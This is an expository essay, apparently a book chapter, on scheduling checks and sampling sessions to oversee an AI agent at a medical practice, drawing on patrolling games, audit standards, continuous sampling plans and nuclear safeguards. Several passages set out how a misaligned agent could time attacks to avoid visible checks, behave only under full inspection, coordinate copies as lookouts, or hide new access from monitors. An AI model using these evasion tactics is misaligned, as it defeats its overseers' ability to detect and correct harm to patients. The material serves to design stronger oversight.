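Dividing the existing checks between the two purposes works badly. Suppose the overseer alternates between the next stop on a tour and a random place. No place goes more than 20 periods between checks, but an agent that sees the checks can time its attack to overlap with two tour stops, both at other places, and only one random check, which has a 10% chance of catching it.

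A better mix still checks one place drawn independently at random each period, and adds an extra check whenever a place has gone unchecked for a set number of periods. Because the random checks continue, an agent that sees everything still faces a 27.1% chance of interception. With ten places, a limit of 30 periods requires only about 4 extra checks per 100 periods, because random draws rarely leave a place unchecked for that long. A limit of 20 requires about 14, and a limit of 10 about 54. The longest limit that the ceiling allows is therefore the best choice.

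### When the harm grows until someone notices

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes "critical time" from "playing for time". The patrolling game is an example of the first, because a check that comes after the attack has finished is worthless. The second applies if the medical agent sets up a rule that forwards patients' letters to an outsider. A late check can still find the rule, and the harm depends on how many days it has been running.

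The ranking of the schedules changes when the agent wants its violation to last as long as possible. If the agent sees the checks and starts its violation right after one, the tour takes 10 periods to find it. Independent draws also take 10 periods on average but sometimes far longer, and shuffled rounds can take 14.5 on average if the agent picks its round well. If the agent can't see the checks, the tour takes only 5.5 periods on average, while independent draws still take 10. The tour is therefore at least as good as independent draws when harm builds up over time, although it was useless against a quick attack by an agent that could see it.

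Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, analysed this problem as a game between an inspector and the operator of a facility. Thorough inspections at the beginning and end of a fixed period, such as a year, always find any violation, and the inspector can make k lighter ones in between. The operator decides at the start whether to violate the rules at once or wait, and if it waits, it decides again after each inspection. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected.

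If there is one perfect inspection during a 30-day period, the best date for it is day 15. An operator that starts at once goes undetected for 15 days, and so does one that waits until the inspection is over. Any other date would let the operator go undetected for longer with one of these options.

If the inspection has a detection probability of 0.8, it should come slightly earlier. With an inspection on day t, an operator that starts at once goes undetected for an average of 0.8t + 0.2 × 30 days, and one that waits until just after the inspection goes undetected for 30 − t days. These are equal when the inspection is at about day 13, and both are then almost 17 days. The inspector should space k perfect inspections evenly, which makes the expected time to detection the length of the period divided by k + 1.

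Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the inspector doesn't need to randomise these dates and can make them public. Secrecy does help if the operator can't see the inspection and has to plan everything at the start. The inspector can then choose the date at random in a way that reduces the expected time to detection from 15 days to 30/e, or about 11 days.

These results are for a single facility. Randomness becomes useful again when one patroller has to cover places of unequal importance. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a small example. Two targets lie on opposite sides of a midpoint, and each step takes one unit of time. An undetected attack does 1 unit of damage per unit of time at the first target and 2 at the second. The attacker knows the patroller's strategy and sees every move, including the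 one just beginning.

Under any fixed route, the attacker can do at least 8 units of damage by waiting until the patroller leaves the high-damage target to visit the low-damage one next. It then has at least four units of time before she returns. If she instead chooses at random each time she reaches the midpoint, the expected damage falls only to 7.7, even with the best possible odds. If she also remembers which target she just visited, she can reduce it to 6 by always going to the high-damage target after the low-damage one and tossing a coin after the high-damage one.

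Klaška and colleagues also explain why an overseer shouldn't judge a random schedule by its average gap between visits. Suppose a patroller between two targets stays where she is with probability 99% and switches with probability 1%. Each target gets half of her visits, so the average gap is two periods, the same as if she alternated. But most of those gaps last only one period, because she stayed where she was, and an attack on the target she isn't visiting lasts 100 periods on average.

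### Publishing the odds

An overseer could tell the agent how likely a check is in each place. Stackelberg security games use the same idea. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker sees them, but not each day's draw, before choosing a target. *Continuous Patrolling Games* (Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki, 2020) reports that systems based on game theory have scheduled security checks at Los Angeles airport and Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston.

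Suppose a misaligned agent would gain 10 units from an unchecked export of records, 5 from tampering with bills and 1 from tampering with the appointment book, and that a check on the day it acts reduces the gain to zero. The overseer can check one system a day. Checking each with probability one third leaves the agent an expected gain of 6.7 from exporting records. The overseer does best by checking exports with probability two thirds and billing with probability one third, which lowers the agent's expected gain to 3.3 from either. The appointment book gets no checks because tampering with it would gain the agent only 1.

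Never checking the appointment book is optimal only if the assumed gains are right. If the book matters more to the agent than the overseer thinks, the schedule creates a persistent blind spot. Adding a check whenever a system reaches a set limit, as in the earlier mix, protects against this mistake.

Publishing the odds of a check is also meant to deter attacks. If the agent also loses 30 units whenever a check catches it, an attack worth v units has a negative expected value for the agent once the chance of a check exceeds v/(v + 30). That threshold is 25% for exports, 14% for billing and 3% for the appointment book. These add up to less than half a check a day, so one daily check would be more than enough to deter all three.

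Deterrence works the same way when an operator gains from delaying detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) counts a violation as deterred when its expected gain is smaller than the gain from behaving legally. If the operator gains 1 unit for each undetected day and loses 5 on detection, six perfect, evenly spaced inspections in a 30-day period are enough, because they reduce the expected time to detection to 4.3 days.

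An inspector loses nothing by announcing its best random strategy when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, as Avenhaus and Krieger explain. When false alarms also hurt both sides, a credible commitment can sometimes persuade an operator that would otherwise have broken the rules to comply.

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using Stackelberg games to allocate AI oversight. An auditor would decide which human feedback to recheck before a model learns from it, how to divide reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, and which model to trust with which task. The paper includes no experiments. They acknowledge that the gains and losses are hard to estimate, that an AI system's possible tasks don't form a neat list of targets, and that attackers won't usually see the whole auditing policy. They still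 assume that attackers do see it, reasonably arguing that a policy that withstands full disclosure should also withstand partial leaks.

### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

Kim and colleagues mainly consider human attackers, such as someone who corrupts training data, along with failures treated as if they struck at the worst possible point. They explicitly avoid attributing agency to the model itself. Deterrence makes good sense for a contractor who might hide an instruction in the agent's memory, since the contractor could be fired, but it is much less certain to work on the agent.

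Checks deter an agent only if it knows about them, takes them into account when it acts, and could lose something that matters to its aims. An agent that exposes credentials because it is following an old note isn't considering the chance of being caught. An agent pursuing one large theft may lose nothing if the overseer shuts it down afterwards. The 30-unit penalty in the example is therefore a guess about the agent's intent, which the overseer is still trying to find out.

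Some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, but deterrence requires more than that. An agent that knows it is being watched could wait for an unwatched moment instead of giving up its plan, and a published schedule would help it find one if any place had low odds of being checked.

An overseer could test whether the chance of a check deters the agent by giving copies of it the same tempting tasks and telling different copies that the chance is 0%, 10% or 50%. If violations fall as the stated chance rises, the agent responds to the odds, at least in tests. If they don't, the overseer should set the penalty for being caught to zero when calculating how to allocate checks. Zero is probably the safer assumption even if violations do fall, because the copies may have recognised the test. A schedule that assumes no penalty still intercepts attacks when deterrence fails.

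The patrolling models don't settle the matter, because their attacker always attacks. In Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas's model, a uniform makes interception less likely. They therefore suspect that police wear uniforms mainly to deter, but they leave deterrence to later work.

### Where software differs from a building

An agent can send a file in less than a second, while a thief needs time to take a painting off a wall. With m = 1, the chance of interception in the ten-place game is 10% under any of the first three schedules, if the agent can't see the checks. Alpern, Lidbetter and Papadaki note that in the continuous version of the game, where a patroller walks along a network of roads or pipes, an attacker who needs no time wins almost surely. Garrec (2018) shows in *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* that the patroller gains nothing by moving against such an attacker. The outcome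 depends only on whether she is close enough at the moment of the attack.

The overseer can respond by making the action take longer. If the mail system waits three periods before sending any message that contains patient records, m rises from 1 to 3 and the tour's chance of interception rises from 10% to 30%. With a ten-period hold, the tour checks every such message before it leaves, even if the agent sees every check. In general, a hold at least as long as the longest gap guarantees a check in time, which is a strong practical reason to limit the gap. The hold has to be outside the agent's control, and some work, such as an urgent referral, can't wait.

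Alarms also help more when overseeing software than when guarding a building. Garrec considers a patroller who learns where the attack is as soon as it begins and wins if she gets there before it ends. An overseer of software can open any log at once, so an alarm combined with a short hold may achieve more than a patrol, at least for attacks that set off the alarm.

Copies of an agent can also act together. If ten copies attack all ten places during the same three periods, the tour catches exactly three of them and seven succeed. The overseer is certain to catch at least one, which is enough if the goal is to detect an attack once, but most of the harm still happens. Copies can also act as lookouts for each other. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki mention an attacker with a confederate who reports when the patroller leaves a place. Similarly, an agent that notices a check in the mailbox could tell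 another working in billing. An overseer who relies on checks being invisible should therefore assume that if one copy notices a check, the others may soon know about it.

There can also be several overseers. Spacing patrollers evenly along the same tour multiplies the chance of interception by their number, up to certainty. With ten places and a three-period attack, four automated monitors can be spaced so that no place goes more than three periods without a check, and an attack of that length can't avoid them by timing. If the monitors were copies of one another, they would still share any persistent blind spot.

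Finally, the number of places an agent can act may grow, unlike the number of rooms in a museum. The agent may gain a tool, open a new account or start a second agent to do part of its work. Checking only the places on a list offers no protection in a place that nobody has added to it. The overseer should draw each check from a current record of everything the agent can reach. That record has to come from the systems that grant access, because an agent with something to hide could leave a place out.

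## Choosing how many sessions to review and reading a clean result

An overseer who has decided where and when to look must also decide how many sessions to read and what to conclude if none contains a fault. Financial auditors have the same problem because they can rarely examine every transaction, and their professional standards describe what they can conclude from a sample.

### What auditors may conclude from a sample

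In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The international equivalent is ISA 530, which New Zealand's External Reporting Board adopted as *ISA (NZ) 530 Audit Sampling* (2011).

Both start from a population, which is everything the auditor wants to reach a conclusion about. For the medical practice, it might be every session the agent ran in June. The auditor then sets a tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of departures from the rules, or faults, that they will accept. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than the same examination of the whole population would. Nonsampling risk covers every other way of being wrong, such as reading a faulty session without recognising the fault. Reading more sessions reduces only the sampling risk.

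The PCAOB gives an example with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. If none of the 60 departs from the rules, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If two or more do, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, about 42% of such samples would contain two or fewer departures.

Some less obvious auditing rules are worth copying for AI agents. A sample of recorded items can't reveal items that nobody recorded, so an auditor looking for unrecorded sales starts from the shipping documents. An overseer looking for sessions missing from the agent's log could likewise start from the mail server and trace each message back to a logged session. If the paperwork for a selected item is missing and nothing else can replace it, the auditor ordinarily counts the item as a departure. A session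 with no log should therefore count as faulty, because otherwise missing logs could make an agent's results look better.

The External Reporting Board also allows auditors to dismiss a departure as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work to show that the rest of the population is unaffected. Finding 298 clean sessions is not enough to show that one bad session was a fluke. If a departure looks deliberate, both standards require the auditor to consider more than the number of departures.

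### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose a share p of sessions is faulty, and a reviewer who recognises every fault reads n sessions at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

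| Sessions read | Bound if none is faulty | Bound if none is faulty and the reviewer finds 80% of faults | Bound if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.125% | 0.16% |

Ruling out a fault rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as much reading. The total number of sessions hardly matters unless it is small. If the practice's agent ran only 600 sessions in June and the overseer read 299 of them, a clean result would rule out more than four faulty sessions in the month, or a fault rate above 0.67%.

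The 95% means that if the true fault rate were 1%, fewer than one in twenty samples of 299 sessions would come back clean. It isn't the probability that this agent's fault rate is below 1%. To get that probability, the overseer needs a starting belief about the rate, as with Bayes' rule earlier. If the overseer starts by treating every fault rate as equally likely, the probability also comes out at about 95%.

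The third column allows for a detection probability of 0.8. Faulty sessions then raise an alarm at a rate of 0.8p instead of p, so the overseer has to divide the bound by 0.8. Reading 373 sessions instead of 299 would bring it back to 1%. The 0.8 is an estimate from 50 planted faults, with an interval of 67% to 89%, so the bound after 299 clean sessions could be from 1.1% to 1.5%. This correction works only if misses are random. If the check consistently misses some kind of fault, the sample sets no limit on how common that kind is.

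### Rare and grave acts

A bound of 1% is reassuring for appointments booked at the wrong time, but much less so for the theft of a patient list, where one case is too many. Suppose the agent's supplier oversees 10,000 sessions a month across many practices, and exactly one of them contains such a theft. A random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including that session. To have a 95% chance, the supplier would have to read 9,500 sessions. Even if 98 sessions contained thefts, a random sample of 299 would have a just over 5% chance of missing them all.

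For a single bad session,

chance of catching it = share of sessions reviewed × detection probability

Suppose one of 10,000 sessions contains a theft, and a close reading takes ten minutes and recognises 80% of thefts. Reading 299 sessions then takes about 50 hours and catches the theft 2.4% of the time. An automatic check that recognises only 30% of thefts but runs on all 10,000 sessions catches it 30% of the time. Any check that runs on every session is better than the close reading in this example if its detection probability is above 2.4% and someone can deal with its false alarms.

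The overseer should therefore use software to check every session for acts that are too serious to leave to sampling and that leave a trace software can recognise, such as patient records going to an unfamiliar address. Close reading of a sample suits faults that are common enough for the measured rate to be informative, or that take judgement to recognise. If the sample is drawn from sessions that passed the software check, close reading also helps the overseer find what that check misses.

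Auditors divide their work in a similar way. The PCAOB tells them to examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting some sampling risk, and to sample from the rest. They can also stratify the rest, which means splitting it into groups of similar items. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 sessions involve sending records outside the practice. A random sample of 299 would contain about 15 of them. If all 299 are clean, the overseer can conclude that the problem rate is below 1% across all sessions, but only that it is below 18% among those 500, which matter most.

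Reading 150 of the risky sessions and 149 of the others lowers the bound for the risky group to 2%, but raises the bound for the whole population to about 1.9%. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile. But the overseer has to keep the two groups' results separate, because a sample from one group supports conclusions only about that group. For example, finding that a fifth of the sessions flagged by a monitor are bad doesn't show that a fifth of all sessions are bad.

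Accountants also sample individual units of money and examine the item each unit belongs to, so larger items are more likely to be picked. An overseer could similarly sample patient records instead of sessions, and review the sessions that touched them. If the agents handle 30,000 records in the month, a session that touches 300 of them has a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 299 records, compared with 3% in a sample of sessions. This method finds bulk exports very well, but it would rarely find the theft of one celebrity's file.

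### Why a clean result ages

An audit opinion covers a period that has ended, so, like Monday's tests, it becomes less useful as time passes. Ideally, the auditor selects items from the whole period. If testing stops early, the auditor needs to do more work on the remaining months.

To make a continuing claim about the fault rate, the overseer needs a rolling window of reviewed sessions and an assumption about how the agent changes. Suppose the practice's agent runs 20 sessions a day and a reviewer reads ten of them. Finding no faults for 30 days supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, while six days support only "below 5%". If the fault rate jumped to 5% yesterday, the 30-day window contains only ten reviewed sessions from after the jump, and there is a 60% chance that all ten are clean. The reviewer needs about six days after the jump to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault.

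A shorter window therefore gives a looser bound, but on an average that is less likely to be out of date. If, as assumed earlier, a sound agent has a 0.2% chance of changing for the worse each day, the chance of such a change is 6% over 30 days and 1% over six days. It makes sense to report bounds for both windows, such as "below 1% over the month, and below 5% over the past week." This is similar in form to the two-level requirement from the surveillance game, which has a loose ceiling and a tighter one.

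Repeated sampling also weakens the claim. If the true rate is 5% and the overseer reads a fresh sample of 59 sessions every week, two or three of the weekly samples each year will contain no faults by chance. The overseer should also fix the length of the window in advance, because someone who restarts the count after every fault can always report a clean run.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

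Factories had to solve this problem for production lines that never stop. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge proposed a plan, now known as CSP-1, that adjusts the amount of inspection to recent results. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes how it works:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of faults.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen so that the inspector can't favour any of them.
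3. On finding a fault, go back to inspecting every item.

The inspector replaces or repairs every faulty item they find. Let p be the fault rate and q = 1 − p. A stretch of full inspection lasts (1 − q^i)/(pq^i) items on average, and a stretch of sampling lasts 1/(fp). Combining the two gives the share of all items that the inspector examines in the long run:

F = f / (f + (1 − f)q^i)

The fault rate that remains after inspection is p(1 − F). The table shows the results for f = 0.1 and i = 50.

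| Fault rate before inspection | Average stretch of full inspection | Average stretch of sampling | Share inspected | Fault rate remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 items | 1,000 items | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 87 items | 500 items | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 167 items | 250 items | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1,930 items | 100 items | 96% | 0.4% |

The remaining rate peaks near 2.2% when p is about 4%. There are fewer faults to let through at lower p, and at higher p the plan is in full inspection most of the time and removes nearly all of them. The 2.2% limit holds for any constant p, which makes the plan attractive to an overseer who doesn't know how often the agent goes wrong.

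Dodge chose f based on how quickly the plan should detect a sudden deterioration. The calculation is the same as for the zero-fault bound. With f = 0.1, a jump to a fault rate of 5% has a 95% chance of being detected within about 600 items, which is a month's work for the practice's agent. If that is too slow, the overseer has to sample more.

The plan suits work that the practice can hold back or undo, because it depends on someone being able to correct faults. If a reviewer approves the agent's letters before they go out, the reviewer can fix a bad one, and the table applies. If the reviewer reads the letters a day after the agent sends them, the plan still yields information, but patients experience faults at rate p.

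The reviewer also has to recognise the faults. If the reviewer catches only 80% of the faults in the sessions inspected, the remaining rate at p = 4% rises from 2.2% to 2.8%. At p = 20% it is 4%, and it keeps rising with p because a fifth of all faults get through even under full inspection, so the limit is no longer guaranteed. Long stretches of full inspection may make detection worse. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) notes that inspecting everything is such a large task that people usually do it carelessly.

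ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which also covers data and records, allows the plan only where inspection is quick and easy, enough people are on hand to inspect everything when necessary, and the process is capable of stable quality. It also lets the responsible authority demand inspection of every unit for critical defects, so even in a factory the plan may apply only to lesser faults. The US military's *MIL-STD-1916* adds that full inspection must resume if the product's configuration changes or production stops for more than three operating days. An overseer could use almost the same rule and return to reading every session when the supplier replaces the model.

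### An agent that behaves only under full inspection

Dodge's limit also depends on faults occurring at random. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) explains that this means every item is equally likely to be faulty, and a fault in one item doesn't change the probability of a fault in another. Both conditions fail if an agent behaves well whenever it knows that someone is checking everything.

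Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but a different one:

(1 − f) / (1 + if)

For f = 0.1 and i = 50, this is 15%, almost seven times Dodge's figure. An agent could reach it by behaving perfectly for 50 sessions, until full inspection ends, and then making every session faulty. The overseer samples one session in ten, so it takes ten sessions on average to catch the agent, and nine faulty ones get through. The overseer then goes back to full inspection, and the cycle repeats. Nine faulty sessions in every 60 is 15%. The agent only has to know whether full inspection is in force, not which sessions the overseer will sample.

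White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, analysed such worst cases by treating "Nature" as a player who decides when to submit faulty items. Hryniewicz describes this player as an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and reports that critics consider the conditions hardly realistic. That objection is fair for a machine that makes bolts but much weaker for an AI agent, since some models already behave differently when they recognise a test.

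Less frequent misbehaviour doesn't help the overseer much. If the agent misbehaves in only one session in a hundred during sampling, the cycle is longer and the fault rate lower, but nine faulty sessions still get through on average before the overseer finds one. If each is a theft of records, nine is far too many, which is another reason to check for grave acts in every session.

The overseer can lower the worst case from 15% by requiring a longer clean run. With f = 0.1, a run of about 400 clean sessions would bring it back to 2.2%. But an honest agent with a 1% rate of ordinary mistakes would then seldom qualify for sampling, and the overseer would read 86% of its sessions instead of 16%. Hiding the change from full inspection to sampling takes less reading, where it is possible. If every letter waits an hour before it goes out, whether or not anyone reads it, the agent has less evidence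 of when the change happens.

Girshick designed a different plan for checking punched cards at the US Census Bureau. It divides the work into segments of k items, and the inspector checks one random item from each. After finding m faults, the inspector counts the segments sampled so far and starts again if there are at least N. Otherwise, the inspector checks every item in the segments that follow until the total number of segments reaches N. The long-run fault rate then can't exceed (k − 1)/k × m/N, whether or not faults are random. With m = 16, N = 400 and k = 20, the limit is 3.8%.

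The plan's limit holds in the long run because good behaviour doesn't shorten the full inspection. An agent whose every session is faulty reaches 16 faults after 16 segments, by which time 304 faulty sessions have got through. The overseer then reads all of the next 384 segments, or 7,680 sessions, even if every one is clean. The 304 make up 3.8% of the 8,000 sessions in the cycle. That average is much better than 15%, but the faulty sessions all got through in quick succession. Girshick warns that the long run in which the limit holds "may be very long indeed" if k is large.

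### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

The practice depends on its supplier and on the company that develops the model, but it can't sample either one's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine the developers of the most capable models. The paper, published in January 2026 with the launch of the nonprofit institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

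| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | What they could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the systems' internals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff across several functions | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
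| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates are estimates from January, and those for the two highest levels assume large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues also guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use.

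An AAL-4 audit has to be reliable even if the company tries hard to cheat. It would need logs that nobody can alter without leaving evidence, and chips that can prove what they are running. Auditors would take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering. Several independently chosen teams would work without relying on each other, and rewards would encourage staff to report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

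AAL-4 doesn't exist yet, and the paper judged it infeasible in January. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) found that safety claims about AI systems still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had picked, not by independently chosen teams. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), also from September, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for independent assessment in the United States.

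Even a high level wouldn't give the practice a fault rate, because the levels are defined by access and methods. An auditor could see everything at a company without estimating how often its model mishandles patient records. The practice would still need its own sample, or a supplier willing to publish one with its size and detection probability.

For an ordinary overseer, the most useful part of the proposal is how it handles findings that go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to reassess governance and other slow-changing areas once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and automatically monitor fast-changing areas such as settings and behaviour. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version and safety settings, and would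 be downgraded or flagged for review after a material change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

The practice can attach conditions to its own results without waiting for that agreement. "No faults in 299 sessions, 1 to 30 June" should come with the model version, permissions, instructions and estimated detection probability, and the overseer should stop relying on the result when any of these changes.

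## Acting when the ceiling is crossed or the record is broken

When an overseer can no longer rely on an earlier result, somebody has to decide what the agent may do until there is a new result. Nuclear inspectors have worked out rules for a similar problem. They can visit nuclear material only occasionally, have to notice quickly if any goes missing, and sometimes lose track of it.

### How speed of harm sets the gap

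The IAEA's glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. Estimates of this time assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

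For all but the smallest holdings, inspection frequency depends on "timeliness detection goals", usually given as one month, three months and one year.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
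| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals only loosely follow the conversion times. A fully prepared state could convert stolen metal in ten days, well before a monthly inspection revealed the loss.

None of these figures depends on how likely the state is to cheat. When the agency analyses how a state could acquire weapons material, it does not judge whether the state intends to do so. This approach is attractive for an AI overseer because the schedules derived earlier depend on h, the daily chance that an agent goes wrong, and nobody has measured h well. The overseer can more easily find out how fast the agent could do serious harm, and can limit that speed.

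Suppose the medical practice decides that losing 100 patient records would be its significant quantity, and keeps the earlier limit of 20 a day. The agent then needs five days to do that much harm. If the practice takes a day to respond to a bad finding, the longest safe gap between checks of the outgoing mail is

100/20 − 1 = 4 days

The earlier calculation allowed 20 days between checks, so the overseer should use the shorter gap for the mail. Without the limit, the agent could send the whole patient list in a minute, and no schedule of checks would be frequent enough.

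A significant quantity also helps with sampling. The agency's formula for the number of items to examine is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the smallest number a thief would have to tamper with to get a significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. If each of the practice's 600 monthly sessions can touch at most 20 records, taking 100 requires five sessions, and the overseer must read 222 sessions to have a 90% chance of including one. If each session can touch only two records, taking 100 requires 50 sessions, and reading 28 is enough. A tight limit on each session can therefore save a great deal of reading, as long as the reviewer recognises a bad session when they see it.

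### Seals, cameras and a record without breaks

Measuring nuclear material takes time, so inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge to avoid measuring it twice. If the seal and the camera's recording are intact when they return, the old measurement still holds. An agent's overseer can aim for something similar by recording every change to the agent's memory, permissions and model version after Monday's test, so that only what has changed needs rechecking.

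The inspectors check the container and how the seal is attached as well as the seal, because an intact seal means little if the box has a hole in the back. Similarly, a perfect log of the practice's mail system is poor evidence if the agent can also send files through the billing system.

The agency's equipment also reports on its own condition, so inspectors learn early about a dead battery or attempted tampering. An agent's logging system needs to do the same. Otherwise, when the logging system stops working, the overseer may assume that the agent is idle.

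A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone has taken material, since seals also break by accident. The inspectors find out whether any is missing by measuring the material again. Where that would be difficult, they normally use two containment or surveillance measures from the start, so that they are less likely to need a new measurement.

### Iran since June 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), Director General Rafael Grossi put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kg as of the day the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The 440.9 kg contains up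 to 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities.

By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks hadn't affected, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025), but not to the bombed ones. *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (Al-Monitor, 2025) reports that the agency told its member states that month that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium and that verification was "long overdue" after five months. The agency needed access to allay its concerns about possible diversion, though it had not found that Iran had diverted anything.

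In January 2026, the agency warned Iran that it would be unable to rule out diversion without reports and access. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In February, the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles could have been there to remove uranium, repair the tunnels or guard them, so the agency asked to go in and measure.

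At the end of that month, the agency reported that it could not give any information about the stockpile's current "size, composition or whereabouts", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all verification there. By June it had returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It could not verify how much uranium Iran had, how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) Iran had, or whether enrichment had stopped.

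The agency's board then voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand full cooperation, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026). She notes that Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

The latest report, from 13 November 2026, shows little progress. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors still haven't returned to any facility bombed in June 2025. The agency doesn't know exactly where one declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the attacks began. Grossi said in March that he believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, which may well be true, but the agency hasn't verified it. Inspectors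 have now gone 17 months without verifying material that has a conversion time of one to three weeks.

Two of the agency's habits are worth copying. It still quotes the 440.9 kg, but always as an estimate for 13 June 2025, and it gives no figure for today. It also treats its lack of access as a breach that Iran must repair. Lack of access doesn't prove diversion, and Iran has offered another explanation, but the agency can demand to inspect the uranium without first showing that any is missing. An overseer should likewise treat a gap in an agent's logs as a breach and repair it whether or not there is any sign of misbehaviour.

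The cause of the gap still matters for the overseer's belief about intent. Suppose logs fail by accident on 1% of days, and an ill-intentioned agent with access to the logging system would make them fail on 10% of days. A failure then raises the probability of bad intent from 2% to about 17%. If the agent had no means of causing the failure, the probability stays at 2%, although the overseer doesn't know what happened that day.

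The agency depends on Iran's cooperation and can't make it open a tunnel. But an AI overseer can usually switch the agent off, and should settle before deployment who has the technical means and the right to do so.

### A warning level and a stop level

The steps below apply the inspectors' approach to the medical agent, using assumed numbers. Suppose a pause costs the practice $1,000 a day in extra staff time, and a faulty agent does $20,000 of damage a day on average. A pause is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 1,000/20,000, or 5%, which is the ceiling used so far.

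The practice could also leave the agent running but stop it from sending anything outside. If this costs $600 a day and prevents $15,000 of the damage, it is worthwhile above 600/15,000, or 4%. With outside mail blocked, a full pause costs another $400 and prevents the remaining $5,000 of damage, so it is worthwhile only above 8%. An overseer who can narrow the agent's permissions can therefore act earlier than one who can only switch it off, and can keep it working longer.

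| Step | When it begins | What the agent may do | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The probability of a fault reaches 4%, or logs are missing | Everything except send records outside | Brings the next check forward |
| Pause | The probability reaches 8%, or the logs stay missing for longer than the permitted gap | Nothing | Saves the agent's memory, open sessions and logs |
| Reconstruction | The agent has stopped | Nothing | Works out what it did in the missing period |
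| Fresh verification | The reconstruction is finished | Test tasks only, as a copy | Repeats the tests on its current memory and model |
| Restart | The probability is below 1% | Internal work first, outside mail later | Checks at short gaps |

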